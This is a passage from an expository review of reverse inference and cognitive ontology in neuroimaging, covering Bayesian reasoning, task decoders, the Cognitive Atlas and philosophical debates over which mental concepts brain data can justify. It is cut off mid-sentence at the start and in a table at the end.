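P(*Z* | hypothesis 1) > P(*Z* | hypothesis 2).

This comparison doesn't require a prior. It also doesn't require an estimate of how often the region is active across everything else a person might be doing, because each hypothesis describes a particular alternative.

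In the punishment study, for example, two hypotheses are that people enjoy punishing cheats, or that they do it reluctantly, from duty. If the striatum would be active with a probability of 0.6 under the first hypothesis and 0.2 under the second, its activity favours enjoyment by three to one. But the striatum might also respond to any important event. A third hypothesis, that punishing a cheat is important to people but not pleasant, might then give a probability of 0.5, and the activity would barely distinguish it from enjoyment. These numbers are invented, and researchers need other experiments to estimate the real ones. The method works when there are few serious explanations and they predict clearly different activity, but it cannot show that the better of two hypotheses is true.

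Henson has proposed a related use of imaging, in which researchers compare patterns of activity without first identifying what each region does. The comparison tests a theory that two tasks involve the same processes against a theory that at least one process differs. Different patterns of activity support the second theory. Chen and colleagues' comparison of memories for studied pictures with memories from people's lives can serve as an example. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* points out that the method assumes that a process depends on the same regions in every task within the experiment. The method also favours the second theory, because many possible differences would support it, while the first depends on finding none.

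### Inference within a known task

Florian Hutzler objected, also in 2014, that Poldrack's calculation ignores which task people were doing, although researchers nearly always know this. Averaging over every task in a database can make a region look less informative than it is within a single task.

Suppose researchers want to know whether people silently name the pictures they are shown. In earlier experiments with this task, a region was active in 40 per cent of comparisons when people named the pictures and in 5 per cent when they were prevented from naming them. If the region is active now, the Bayes factor is 8, which raises the probability that people are naming the pictures from 0.5 to 0.89. The same region also responds to music and arithmetic, but this does not affect the inference because the experiment involves neither.

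Poldrack's original paper already says that the prior always depends on the task. Hutzler argues that the two frequencies in the Bayes factor do too. To estimate those frequencies, researchers need earlier experiments that varied the process within the same task and had some evidence besides the scan that people used the process. For many tasks, no such experiments exist, but classifiers trained on many tasks can supply some of the missing comparisons.

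Knowing which task people did also narrows the possible explanations for their brain activity, but the task itself can introduce others. *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics* compared how physicists process incongruent and congruent scientific ideas, and used the difference in brain activity to infer processes such as inhibitory control. The paper defends this inference by pointing to the known task, but still calls its interpretation a hypothesis. The task makes pain or hunger an unlikely explanation. But if people also think longer or harder about incongruent ideas, the same regions could be responding to the extra time or effort.

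Behavioural evidence can help by raising the prior probability that a task engages a particular mental process. Poldrack gives the example of Joshua Greene and colleagues, who scanned people considering moral dilemmas and inferred that "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, engage emotion more than "impersonal" ones. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to judge the harmful act appropriate than inappropriate. In impersonal dilemmas, the reverse was true. Greene and colleagues took the delay in personal dilemmas as a sign that people were overcoming an emotional reaction. If that interpretation is right, the behavioural results made emotion a likely explanation even before the scans were considered.

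### Reverse inference in published research

In 2006 Poldrack wrote that nearly every imaging paper, including his own, used reverse inference to explain activity the researchers had not predicted. He later complained that authors cite his criticism as a "fig leaf" and then make the inference anyway. Coraci (2024), in *The Problem of Reverse Inference*, still describes the practice as widespread. These are experts' impressions rather than counts, so they do not show whether reverse inference has become less common.

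The review *Cognitive and Neural Correlates of Mathematical Giftedness in Adults and Children* found that most of the imaging studies it covered inferred mental processes from brain activity without supporting evidence from behaviour during the scan. The intraparietal sulcus, a region that such studies discuss, responds to numbers but also to working memory and attention. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, many papers treated activity in the anterior cingulate as a sign of mental conflict, although physical or mental effort can also activate this region without conflict.

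Research on moral dilemmas is still disputed. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (2025) argues that Greene and colleagues' brain data provide little evidence about whether emotion or deliberation produced a judgement, because the regions involved serve many processes. It does not accept the response times as a substitute for showing that those regions are selective for emotion or deliberation.

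## Using many tasks together to separate mental processes

Few laboratories can scan people in enough tasks to work out which processes a brain region supports. So since the late 2000s, researchers have pooled scans from different experiments, tried to agree on how to label them, and in some studies looked for new categories in the data.

### A shared vocabulary

Researchers can pool results only if they describe them in the same terms. Poldrack and Yarkoni quote four published definitions of working memory. One includes only keeping a limited amount of information active, while another also includes using that information to guide behaviour. They also cite the psychologist Walter Mischel's remark that psychologists don't want to use one another's theories.

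The Cognitive Atlas is an online database of constructs and tasks. Poldrack, Kittur and colleagues (2011) modeled it partly on the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes and cells do. Contributors link entries with relations such as "is a kind of", "is part of" and "is measured by". If verbal working memory is listed as a kind of working memory, and working memory as a kind of memory, a program can infer that verbal working memory is a kind of memory.

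Contributors link a construct to a particular contrast within a task. In Sternberg's memory task, for example, comparing long lists with short ones might measure working memory, while comparing digits that were on the list with digits that were not might measure how people decide on an answer.

The Cognitive Atlas' *Stroop task* entry has links to four constructs:

| Construct | Contrast said to measure it |
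|---|---|
| Conflict detection | Conflicting minus neutral trials |
| Response inhibition | Conflicting minus matching trials |
| Selective attention | Conflicting minus matching trials; also, how this difference depends on the previous trial |
| Conflict adaptation effect | None given |

The entry links response inhibition and selective attention to the same contrast, so anyone who uses it to label scans will give that contrast both labels and will need other tasks to separate the two processes. The last item, the smaller congruency effect after a conflicting trial, is an experimental result rather than an ability.

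A second entry, the Cognitive Atlas' *color-word stroop task*, describes almost the same procedure but links it to mental concepts differently. It connects response inhibition to the contrast of conflicting minus neutral trials, and adds decision making without naming a contrast. Two researchers could therefore label the same scans differently depending on which entry they found.

According to the Cognitive Atlas, which Poldrack leads, people with expertise in psychology, cognitive science or neuroscience can request an account, and contributors can record objections to a definition or link. The founders planned for curators to settle disputes using evidence, and to split a construct into several entries if contributors could not agree on its meaning. But the Cognitive Atlas marks its "Stroop task" entry as unreviewed. A link therefore shows only that someone has claimed that a contrast measures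 a construct.

Missing links are even harder to interpret. In 2011 the database had 708 constructs and 196 tasks, which makes 138,768 possible construct-task pairs, but it had fewer than 900 relations of all kinds. Most pairs had no link, probably because nobody had considered them. Researchers who solve equations for several contrasts need to know which processes a contrast does not involve, and they cannot infer this from a missing link.

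*Revealing Relationships Among Cognitive Functions Using Functional Connectivity* objects that most relations in such databases come from psychologists' common sense instead of data. There are also many competing vocabularies. In *Interdisciplinary perspectives on the development, integration, and application of cognitive ontologies*, Hastings, Frishkoff and colleagues (2014) searched a collection of biomedical vocabularies for "memory" and found more than 150 terms from 30 vocabularies.

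A newer catalogue, still under development, has the same problem. HED's *inhibitory control and conflict monitoring* list links response inhibition to eleven tasks. These include the Stroop, antisaccade and stop-signal tasks, on which people's scores correlate only weakly, and a game in which people risk bursting a balloon to earn more money. The shared label makes these tasks easier to find but is not evidence that they measure one ability.

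Poldrack and Yarkoni think a vocabulary could show when people are only using a word differently, though they do not expect it to settle scientific disputes by itself. Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a memory store belongs to working memory. Each could list the contrasts they think measure working memory. If they agree about what happens in every contrast but one researcher's list is longer, they disagree only about how widely to apply the name. A program could also list contrasts that involve one construct but not another, to help researchers choose an experiment that separates the two.

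Researchers have begun to automate part of this work with language models, programs trained on large amounts of text. In 2025 Dirk Wulff and Rui Mata used them to represent questionnaire items as lists of numbers, so that items with similar meanings had similar numbers. They could then use the numbers to predict how measures would correlate and to find likely jingle and jangle errors, such as two scales with different names but similar items. The method suits questionnaires because the wording of an item shows what it is about. It is less suited to tasks such as the Stroop, because the instruction to name the ink colour doesn't show whether people suppress the word to do so.

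### Identifying a task from brain activity

Decoding means using a classifier to predict from brain activity what a person was doing. In 2009 Poldrack, Yaroslav Halchenko and Stephen Hanson combined eight studies with 130 participants in total. The tasks included taking risks, judging rhymes, reading and stopping a response. The researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns by adjusting the strengths of many connections, to identify which task a person was doing when that person's scan was not in the training data.

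The network was right more than 80 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing among eight tasks. According to slides from the Poldrack Lab, accuracy was 74.6 per cent with only the voxels that were active on average across participants, and 50.8 per cent with only those whose activity fell. Decreases in activity, which researchers often ignore, therefore also help distinguish tasks.

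The network had a small set of internal units between its voxel inputs and its answer. Tasks that produced similar values in these units had similar brain activity, so the researchers could group the tasks and compare the groups with the processes each task was supposed to involve. However, every task came from a different study. The studies used the same scanner, which removes one source of error, but they differed in displays and instructions as well as in the mental processes of interest.

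A later study used a classifier to identify which of 26 contrasts had produced each of 482 brain maps from 338 people. Poldrack and Yarkoni report accuracy above 50 per cent, while one of the laboratory's slides gives 47 per cent for the whole brain. Both are far above the 4 per cent expected from guessing. Accuracy barely fell when the researchers reduced each map to about 100 numbers describing activity in large networks, so the classifier probably did not depend on fine local patterns.

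The classifier often confused similar tasks from different studies, which would be unlikely if it had learned only the peculiarities of each study. Poldrack and Yarkoni take these errors as a sign that it had detected general features of the tasks. Those features could be mental processes, but they could also be simpler things, such as reading words or pressing a button.

Oluwasanmi Koyejo and Poldrack then tried to predict processes directly. They labelled each of the 26 contrasts by hand with the processes it was supposed to involve, and allowed the classifier to give several labels to one map. The classifier predicted many of the processes fairly well, especially those that occurred often in the data. Because the labels reflected the researchers' view of each task, this success depended on the same kind of judgement as the links in the Cognitive Atlas.

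### Which kinds of control can a classifier tell apart?

Researchers divide cognitive control into constructs such as working memory, response selection, response inhibition and task-switching. In 2010 Agatha Lenartowicz and colleagues took results from BrainMap, the database that Poldrack had used to study Broca's area, and trained classifiers to decode, from the pattern of brain activity, which construct an experiment was about.

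The classifiers could distinguish some constructs, including working memory and response inhibition, but could not reliably separate task-switching from the others. Lenartowicz and colleagues suggested that some constructs might correspond better than others to something real in the brain.

Behavioural scores for task-switching are nevertheless reliable and agree well across versions of the procedure, so it would be odd to drop the construct because a classifier could not detect it from published brain-activity coordinates. Switching tasks may also require people to select responses and hold rules in mind, and the classifier may have detected mainly these demands, which other tasks share.

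Poldrack and Yarkoni point out that functional MRI could also miss a real difference between two mental functions if they combine the same basic operations in a different order within a fraction of a second. The scanner would blur the sequence, so the functions would produce nearly the same map.

The philosopher Carrie Figdor replied to Lenartowicz and colleagues that an adequate list of mental processes depends on an adequate list of tasks. Grouping together task-switching experiments that make different demands may cause the classifier to fail. *The cognitive paradigm ontology* (2012) addresses part of this problem by describing experiments in terms of their stimuli, responses and instructions, so researchers can compare tasks without first agreeing on what the tasks measure.

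### Testing on new studies

A classifier that works on new people may still fail on a new experiment. Suppose every working-memory scan in a collection comes from a laboratory that showed letters, and every attention scan from one that showed moving dots. A classifier could identify "working memory" perfectly in new people from the same laboratories by detecting letters. If a third laboratory studied attention with letters, the classifier would label those scans as working memory. Researchers can discover this error only if they test the classifier on whole studies that they left out of its training.

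In *Atlases of cognition with large-scale human brain mapping* (2018), Varoquaux, Schwartz and colleagues combined 30 studies, with 837 people and 196 experimental conditions in total. They trained a decoder on 27 studies, tested it on the other three, and repeated this 100 times with different studies left out. For each brain map, the decoder predicted whether each label applied, so a map from someone who looked at faces and pressed a key with the right hand could be labelled "visual", "faces" and "right hand" at once.

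The decoder worked in two stages because a simpler one made systematic mistakes. If a classifier is trained only to detect "right hand", most of its negative examples will involve no hand movement, so it may label left-hand movements "right hand" too. Varoquaux and colleagues therefore trained some first-stage classifiers to compare closely related labels, such as left hand and right hand, and others to compare one label with everything else. The second stage combined the classifiers' results.

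They also used related labels to draw brain maps. For pictures of places, the contrast was

contrast(*v*) = places(*v*) − [faces(*v*) + objects(*v*) + scrambled pictures(*v*)] / 3.

This subtraction removes most of the activity that comes from seeing any picture. The researchers kept only voxels that responded in such a contrast and also helped the decoder predict the label. For places, this left mainly a region on the underside of the brain that earlier researchers had linked to scenes.

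Varoquaux and colleagues measured the decoder's performance by the area under the curve, because accuracy would be misleading for rare labels. If only 2 per cent of maps involve moving the left foot, a decoder that never predicts "left foot" will be right 98 per cent of the time. The area under the curve is the probability that the decoder gives a randomly chosen map with the label a higher score than a randomly chosen map without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

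By this measure, the decoder could predict most labels in new studies, and did better than simpler decoders and Neurosynth. It did worse on new studies than on new people from the studies it was trained on, so some of what it had learned was specific to those studies. It predicted "digits" poorly, and its brain map for that label made little sense. Varoquaux and colleagues concluded that their data were unsuitable for mapping "digits".

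These results are good evidence that some labels apply across experiments, but the labels are mostly simple. Of the 19 labels the researchers list, 17 describe what people saw or heard, or which body part they moved, and the other two are "calculation" and "language". Constructs such as response inhibition appeared in too few studies to test.

*Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images* (2022) extended the approach to about 54,000 maps that researchers had shared online. A program labeled each map with the Cognitive Atlas constructs named in its description. Classifiers trained on these maps could identify more than 50 constructs in new studies. The larger collection covers more of psychology, but a map's description may mention "working memory" only because the task has that name.

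Testing a classifier on studies left out of its training does not rule out that it has learned to recognize a task rather than a mental process. If nearly every laboratory measures working memory with the n-back, a classifier may learn to recognize the n-back and still do well on data from new laboratories. A harder test would be to train it on digit span and delayed matching, then check whether it detects working memory during the n-back.

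### Labels that combine several processes

Even if a classifier can predict a label in new studies, the label may not name a single process. Researchers could, for example, label scans "schoolwork" when people do sums or spell words, and "sport" when they imagine playing tennis or football. A classifier would probably learn to tell these apart in new people and new studies, since the schoolwork tasks involve symbols and the sport tasks involve imagined movement. Its success would show that the two groups of tasks differ in the brain, but not that the brain has a schoolwork process.

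In a less artificial example, Varoquaux and colleagues found that activity in part of the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, helped to predict the label "calculation". Earlier research had linked the same area to working memory, which people need for mental arithmetic, but the decoder could not predict "working memory" because it was not one of the labels. Similarly, the amygdala became associated with "faces", perhaps because faces arouse emotion and there was no label for emotion.

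Researchers can reduce this problem by including tasks that separate the candidates, such as a memory task without numbers and a number task that requires little memory. They would still have to think of the missing process first, so some researchers have tried to find categories without choosing the labels in advance.

### Finding categories in the data

In 2012 Poldrack and others used a program to search the articles collected by Neurosynth for topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together. One topic included "narrative", "discourse" and "comprehension", and articles about it tended to report activity in the language network. Other researchers have grouped brain areas that are often active together and then looked up the tasks that activate each group. Both methods rely on experiments that scientists designed with existing constructs in mind.

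A second approach is to give the same people a wide range of tasks. In a 2019 study, Maedbh King and colleagues had 24 people do 26 tasks, with 47 conditions, over four scanning sessions. The tasks ranged from pressing keys and watching actions to recalling personal memories and working out what other people believed. The researchers focused on the cerebellum. They recorded each voxel's response to every condition and used a program to group voxels with similar responses into ten regions.

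The divisions did not follow the visible folds that anatomists use to divide the cerebellum. The researchers split the tasks into two overlapping sets and found that boundaries from one set predicted changes in response in the other, so the regions were not specific to one selection of tasks. But the researchers still needed existing words to describe the regions, and "divided attention" was the best description of two of the ten.

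In a 2020 study, Tomoya Nakai and Shinji Nishimoto used many more tasks with fewer people. Six participants did 103 short tasks, including judging pictures, calculating, remembering and imagining. The researchers modelled each person's brain activity separately, then grouped the tasks by the activity they produced. The largest groups corresponded roughly to vision, hearing, movement, language, memory and introspection.

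Nakai and Nishimoto also described each task by how closely its brain activity resembled the Neurosynth maps for 715 terms. They could use these descriptions to predict activity in tasks they had left out of training. This is a stronger test than recognizing a familiar task in a new person, but it does not replace a test on new studies, because the same six people did all the tasks in the same scanner. The predictions also depended on Neurosynth's vocabulary, although the groups of tasks did not.

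### Data-driven domains and RDoC

In a 2021 study, Elizabeth Beam and colleagues analysed nearly 20,000 brain-imaging articles and counted how often words for mental functions occurred in articles that reported activity in each brain structure. They grouped structures associated with similar words and used the most closely associated words to define a domain for each group. A version with six groups included domains for memory, reward, vision and language.

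The researchers compared their domains with the Research Domain Criteria, or RDoC, a framework for research on mental disorders that the US National Institute of Mental Health began to develop around 2009. It lets researchers study functions that may be disturbed in several disorders, instead of starting from diagnoses such as depression. Groups of experts chose its domains, which now cover negative emotion, positive emotion, cognition, social processes, arousal and movement. Each domain contains narrower constructs, with related evidence from genes, brain circuits, behaviour and people's own reports.

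Beam and colleagues tested how well each framework's links between words and brain structures held up in articles they had set aside. Their own domains did better than those of RDoC and the standard manual of psychiatric diagnoses. This is evidence that the experts' categories are not the best summary of the imaging literature. It is weaker evidence against RDoC as a guide to mental disorders, because the new domains were fitted to imaging articles, while RDoC was meant to organize other kinds of evidence as well.

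The method also assigned each brain structure to only one domain. This makes the domains easy to compare, but it means the method cannot test whether one structure contributes to several domains, which is one of the main questions. If the amygdala contributes to both memory and reward, for example, the method would still assign it to only one domain.

### How the choice of tasks changes the categories

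Any method that groups regions by their responses can separate them only if some task makes them respond differently. Suppose researchers measure three regions in four tasks, with these invented results:

| Task | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing a mixture of faces and houses | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tapping a finger | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Viewing faces only | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Viewing houses only | 1 | 3 | 0 |

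With only the first two tasks, regions A and B have identical responses, so a program would group them together, and researchers might call the group "vision". With all four tasks, the same program, applied to the same brains, could separate a region that responds more to faces from one that responds more to houses.

Including many similar tasks can also distort the result. Programs often select the categories that explain the most variation in the data. If 20 of 30 tasks involve language, differences among the language tasks will account for much of the variation, and the program may produce several language categories but only one for everything else. Published studies are also an uneven sample of tasks, because they reflect what scientists have found interesting and can do in a scanner.

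Behavioural data have the same weakness, although adding measures can also make a category disappear. Eisenberg and colleagues suspected that this had happened to response inhibition in their study.

Researchers can check how much the choice of tasks matters by comparing categories from different sets of tasks, as King and colleagues did. They can also combine datasets. In 2024 Caroline Nettekoven and colleagues used seven datasets to make a map of the cerebellum, which predicted the boundaries between regions better than earlier maps based on single datasets. This suggests that one set of tasks is not enough to find all the boundaries, although some of the improvement may have come from having more participants.

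Larger collections do not always contain the comparison researchers need. Psych-101, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025, has data from more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments, a far wider range than any scanning study covers. But the experiments had mostly different participants, so researchers cannot use it to find out whether people who do well at one task also do well at most of the others. For that they still need to give many tasks to the same people, which limits how many tasks they can include.

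## Whether brain data can decide which mental concepts to keep

A common view is that the right list of mental abilities is the one that matches the brain. Francken gives an example in *How to build a cognitive ontology*. If people use the same neural mechanism to switch tasks and to hold back a response, then on this view psychologists should merge the two constructs into one. Critics reply that brain data can help correct the list but cannot settle it, and some think that everyday words such as "belief" never had to match the brain.

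### Replacing, rebuilding or revising the list

From around 1980 the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland argued that people's ordinary explanations of one another, in terms of beliefs and desires, amount to a theory of what causes behaviour, and so could be false. Paul Churchland thought the theory probably was false, since it explained little about sleep, learning or mental illness and had hardly improved in centuries. He expected neuroscience to replace it, as chemistry replaced the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Philosophers call this position eliminativism. Dewhurst notes in *Folk psychological and neurocognitive ontologies* that Churchland even imagined people learning to report their own inner states in neuroscientific terms.

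Dewhurst thinks brain imaging has given eliminativists a new argument, because constructs that come from everyday words do not match the brain's regions. Price and Friston's label for the fusiform region, "sensorimotor integration", already has no everyday counterpart. Anderson would go further and stop giving each region a single function. He describes a region by a profile of how strongly it responds to many kinds of task. One region in the left parietal cortex, for example, responds most to inhibition tasks and somewhat less to tasks that involve vision or learning movements. No everyday word describes such a profile. But researchers still use familiar constructs to sort the tasks, so if "inhibition" covers several abilities, the profile will be misleading too.

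Others would revise the list of mental concepts piece by piece. Other things being equal, Poldrack and Yarkoni prefer a model of mental processes that maps systematically onto known biological structures. Researchers can't use that preference alone to decide whether to keep a concept when brain data count against it but behavioural data support it, as happened with task-switching.

Dewhurst accepts that neuroscientists may end up with a very different list, but he denies that this threatens everyday concepts. Saying that someone believes it will rain means that they are likely to act as though it will, for instance by taking an umbrella. Calling someone brave describes how they tend to behave in danger. Neither statement describes a mechanism in the head, so no discovery about mechanisms could refute it. This defence works well for "belief" and "brave", but less well for working memory, which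 psychologists posit as something inside a person that helps to cause what they do.

### One function in many mechanisms

Jerry Fodor, the Churchlands' main opponent, argued in 1974 that psychology is independent of neuroscience. Psychologists define their concepts by what a state or process does, and different mechanisms can do the same thing. Insects and mammals both see, for example, although their eyes have very different structures.

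Khalidi separates two versions of this argument. Multiple realizability is the claim that different mechanisms could perform the same mental function, whether or not any actually do. Multiple realization is the factual claim that they do, in different species, in different people, or in one person at different times. Multiple realization requires alternative mechanisms, each able to perform the function. Several regions working together on one ability would not be an example, because researchers could match the ability to the whole set.

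Multiple realizability shows that a mental ability and a mechanism are not the same thing by definition, but brain data could still be useful for sorting human abilities. If all people happened to remember events through the same mechanism, researchers could use that mechanism to recognize remembering in people, even if an octopus remembered events through a different one.

Khalidi therefore also argues that scientists often identify a mental ability partly by a creature's surroundings and history, while neuroscientists mostly identify brain structures without referring to either. Vervet monkeys, for instance, have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A scientist explaining what this system does and why has to mention the predators and the evolutionary pressures that shaped it, but need not know which circuits produce the calls. If the same circuits could serve different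 functions in different surroundings, even a complete description of the brain would not determine the list of mental abilities.

Khalidi admits that neuroscientists can also take surroundings and history into account, but replies that the facts that matter for classifying brain structures are not always those that matter for classifying abilities. This difference has to be shown case by case, and it is more plausible for alarm calls than for holding a digit in mind for two seconds.

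### A neuroscientist who believed in Kant

Gessell (2021), in *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, doubts that the usual kind of evidence can justify a whole vocabulary of mental concepts. Hermann is an invented neuroscientist who secretly accepts the psychology of the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant. He scans people while they reflect on statements and finds brain areas that are active when they exercise what Kant called the faculty of judgement. He finds different areas for different logical forms of judgement, and supports his results with behavioural experiments. His colleagues have to admit that his evidence is as good as theirs, so they cannot reject his concepts without casting doubt on their own.

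Subtraction will show some difference in brain activity between almost any two conditions, a real weakness that the story relies on. Gessell adds that scans can at best show which of two constructs does better, and cannot show that either belongs in the right set of mental concepts.

In his view, starting from the data does not avoid the problem. One group of researchers found four networks in hundreds of scans of people at rest, without using any psychological categories. They then borrowed the names "auditory", "control", "default mode" and "visual" from earlier studies. Fodor and Ernie Lepore had made a similar objection to Paul Churchland, who proposed that a concept such as "dog" is a position in a space of possible brain activity, with dimensions such as furriness. They asked what entitled him to call a dimension "furriness". Even an eliminativist needs existing words to say what brain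 activity is about.

Gessell concludes that psychologists should be instrumentalists, choosing concepts because they are useful for some purpose and not because they are true. One of his examples is a personality questionnaire developed in China. It measures "Interpersonal Relatedness", a factor that includes harmony and "face" and does not reduce to the five factors of the standard Western model. He suggests there may be no fact about whether such a trait is real. But the questionnaire also includes categories from the standard model, so it is better evidence that the Western list was incomplete than that two incompatible lists can describe people equally well.

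Hermann's success is also invented, and real constructs often fail hard tests. Scores on different inhibition tasks correlate only weakly, and decoders have failed to recognize some labels in new studies. A real researcher who claimed that two forms of judgement were separate processes would have to predict which new tasks involve each one, and those predictions could be wrong. Correct predictions would not prove the claim, since a classifier might also separate "schoolwork" from "sport", and neither is a single mental process. Gessell has a strong case that brain activity alone is weak evidence for a construct, but a much weaker one that researchers will find good evidence for any construct they like.

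He makes an exception for attempts to build new categories from the evolution of simple behaviour, because he thinks it is too early to judge them. Krickel and Goddu, in *Cognitive ontology in terms of cognitive homology*, also look to evolution, but they start from existing concepts. They want to group mental abilities across species much as biologists group a bat's wing and a human arm as versions of one structure. Two abilities would be the same if they developed through the same evolutionarily conserved mechanism, including the learning it requires. Human grammar and birdsong, for example, both depend on hearing adults early in life and on practice, and some of the brain cells involved are similar. Krickel and Goddu do not yet claim that grammar and birdsong are one ability, because nobody has identified every necessary part of either mechanism.

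### Several lists for different purposes

Pluralists hold that scientists may need more than one list of mental abilities. A pluralist can be a realist rather than an instrumentalist about these lists. Khalidi thinks that many causes interact in the mind, so several real categories can be similar to one another. A psychologist might study a regularity found in all people, or a more detailed one found only within one culture. The choice depends on the question, but in both cases the category has to capture real connections between causes and effects.

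Khalidi and Gessell could therefore use the same two lists and still disagree about what their usefulness shows. Khalidi thinks a category that supports many successful predictions and explanations probably corresponds to something real. Gessell considers the related argument that psychology could not be so successful if its concepts were badly wrong, but he dismisses it with a joke. A better reply would be that incompatible lists have been equally successful, but he would need a real case like Hermann's to support it.

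### The circle from tasks to mechanisms and back

Francken and colleagues argue that researchers cannot use brain mechanisms to decide which mental abilities exist, because they need some idea of the abilities before they can say which mechanisms are the same.

The main example is response inhibition. In the stop-signal task, a shape starts one process that leads to a key press, and a tone starts another that cancels it. The person stops if the second process finishes first. Suppose, with invented times, that pressing takes 500 milliseconds from the shape and stopping takes 220 from the tone. If the tone sounds 200 milliseconds after the shape, stopping finishes at 420 and the person does not press. If it sounds at 300, stopping would finish at 520, too late to prevent the press. Times vary from trial to trial, so researchers look for the delay between shape and tone at which people stop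 about half the time. Here that would be about 280 milliseconds, so the estimated stopping time is 500 − 280 = 220 milliseconds.

In the Simon task, a shape on the right may call for a press with the left hand. Psychologists often assume that people start preparing a right-hand press and have to interrupt it. If so, both tasks involve response inhibition. But the Simon task might instead measure how people select between two competing responses, without interrupting either. Similar results on the two tasks would not show which account is correct, because researchers would count the similarity as evidence about response inhibition only if they already thought that both tasks measured it.

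Researchers could next check whether the two tasks engage the same brain mechanism. Suppose they knew exactly what happens in the brain during both tasks.

| Feature used to compare the mechanisms | Stop-signal task | Simon task | Same mechanism? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signal does | Blocks a prepared key press | Blocks a prepared key press | Yes |
| How far the signal reaches | All movement | One hand only | No |
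| What sets off the signal | A tone | A conflict between position and answer | No |

The second row concerns what Francken and colleagues call the abstraction problem, which is how much detail to include. No two mechanisms are identical cell for cell, even in one person from one moment to the next, so researchers who counted every difference would have to treat every event as a separate kind of mechanism. The same choice arises with magnets. A natural lodestone and an electromagnet both attract iron but become magnetic in different ways, so they are one kind of thing in a coarse description and two in a finer one.

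The third row raises the boundary problem of what to count as part of the mechanism. Hearing the tone could be the first step of stopping or only a condition for it, just as an electromagnet's power supply could be part of the magnet or something the magnet needs. Researchers often draw the boundary by subtracting the brain activity measured in a comparison condition, so hearing will look like part of stopping unless that condition also includes tones.

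Which differences matter depends on what researchers want to explain. Whether the signal also reaches the legs matters a great deal for explaining why people freeze when startled, but it may not matter for explaining how they avoid pressing the wrong key. Researchers therefore need a view of what response inhibition is before they can use brain data to find out whether both tasks involve it.

Knowledge of mechanisms is still relevant under this argument. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out the answers. He was responding to small movements of the questioner's head, so nobody now thinks he could do arithmetic as schoolchildren can. But researchers discovered this by testing his behaviour.

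### Is the circle vicious?

Francken and colleagues do not think the circle is vicious, because researchers need not return to the tasks they started with. Researchers can use a new task to decide how to describe a mechanism, then use the mechanism to reconsider the ability and choose better tasks. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes similar progress in the study of temperature. Scientists began with the feeling of heat, built instruments whose readings roughly matched it, and later used the instruments to correct judgments based on the feeling.

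Francken and colleagues' own example is how expectations help people see. Experiments with lines and shapes suggested that the brain suppresses signals that match what a person expects, while another study, with illusory outlines, suggested that it strengthens them. Both can be described coarsely as using expectations to make sense of an unclear picture, but in a finer description they are opposites. Peter Kok and colleagues then ran a third experiment, using tones to tell people which striped pattern to expect. According to Francken and colleagues, the results settled the question for now in favour of strengthening.

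The example shows that a new task can provide new evidence, but it does not fully answer the abstraction problem. Kok and colleagues' experiment could help researchers decide which of two mechanisms the brain uses, but not whether psychologists should count one ability or two if people used both. Francken and colleagues accept that the other mechanism may occur under different conditions. The new task also introduces the assumption that an expectation from a tone works in the same way as one from a familiar shape.

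A better test is whether repeated revision brings tasks, constructs and mechanisms into closer agreement. This happened with temperature, as scientists built thermometers that agreed with one another ever more closely. In psychology, the results are mixed. Researchers who combined several complex span and updating tasks found that the two types of task measured nearly the same thing. But years of better tasks and statistics have not produced a clear common factor for inhibition. Repeated revision can therefore lead to progress, but it doesn't always.

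Finding tasks, constructs and mechanisms that fit one another well would not prove that they are the right ones either. Francken and colleagues concede that a very different set, which nobody has considered, might fit better. They also leave open whether a science could have more than one stable set. If Hermann's Kantian concepts, tasks and brain maps all fitted together, their argument would not rule them out.

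### Starting with tasks

Several philosophers recommend classifying tasks before classifying abilities, since researchers can at least observe what a task requires people to do. Carrie Figdor wants an agreed list of tasks to connect psychology and neuroscience. Researchers would then revise or drop any mental term they could not tie to a stable set of tasks.

Burnston's *Cognitive Ontologies, Task Ontologies, and Explanation in Cognitive Neuroscience* argues that terms such as "memory" and "attention" do not explain behaviour at all. On this view, when someone makes mistakes on the n-back, the explanation is how their brain handled those digits under those instructions. "Working memory" is only a rule of thumb that helps researchers guess which differences between tasks might matter. Burnston also points out that databases such as Neurosynth sort studies by existing mental terms, so they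 can show that the terms fit the brain badly but don't suggest specific replacements.

Explanations tied to single tasks, however, don't explain why people who do well on one set of working-memory tasks tend to do well on others with different materials and rules. A psychologist can explain this by positing a shared ability, and can then predict how people will do on a new task. Burnston would have to explain it by features of information processing that the tasks share, and a psychologist might reasonably call those features working memory.

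Francken and colleagues also draw on two philosophers who study how laboratories use tasks. Jacqueline Sullivan argues that researchers in parts of neuroscience coordinate their experiments too little, which holds back explanation and classification. The stop-signal task, for example, now has versions for monkeys, rats and sheep, but a sheep may not stop in the same way as a person even though the task has the same name. Uljana Feest treats operational definitions as tools for developing a concept. On her view, a researcher can first define response inhibition through the stop-signal task, without claiming that this is all it means, and then revise the definition as results come in.

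### Francken's five steps

In 2025 Francken turned the idea of starting with tasks into a method, which she illustrates with an invented analysis of working memory:

1. Search published papers for every task that researchers use to study working memory. Her example has five: the n-back, card sorting, delayed matching, and digit span with the digits repeated either forwards or backwards.
2. Group the tasks by several criteria separately, such as their history in the literature, the brain activity they produce and how similar experts think they are.
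3. Combine the groupings, giving more weight to the criteria that matter most for the purpose. Her example favours brain activity and expert opinion.
4. Test the combined grouping in the setting where people will use it.
5. Name the groups. In the example, delayed matching and forward digit span become "working memory maintenance", and the other three tasks become "working memory manipulation".

Brain data are therefore one criterion among several. A clinic could add medical evidence and arrive at different groups. As a pluralist, Francken welcomes this.

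She leaves the statistics of the third step to future research, although the result may depend on them. In an invented example, researchers want to know whether delayed matching belongs with forward digit span or with the n-back, and they rate the similarities from 0 to 1.

| Criterion | Similarity to forward digit span | Similarity to n-back |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Brain activity | 0.7 | 0.4 |
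| Expert opinion | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Average with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
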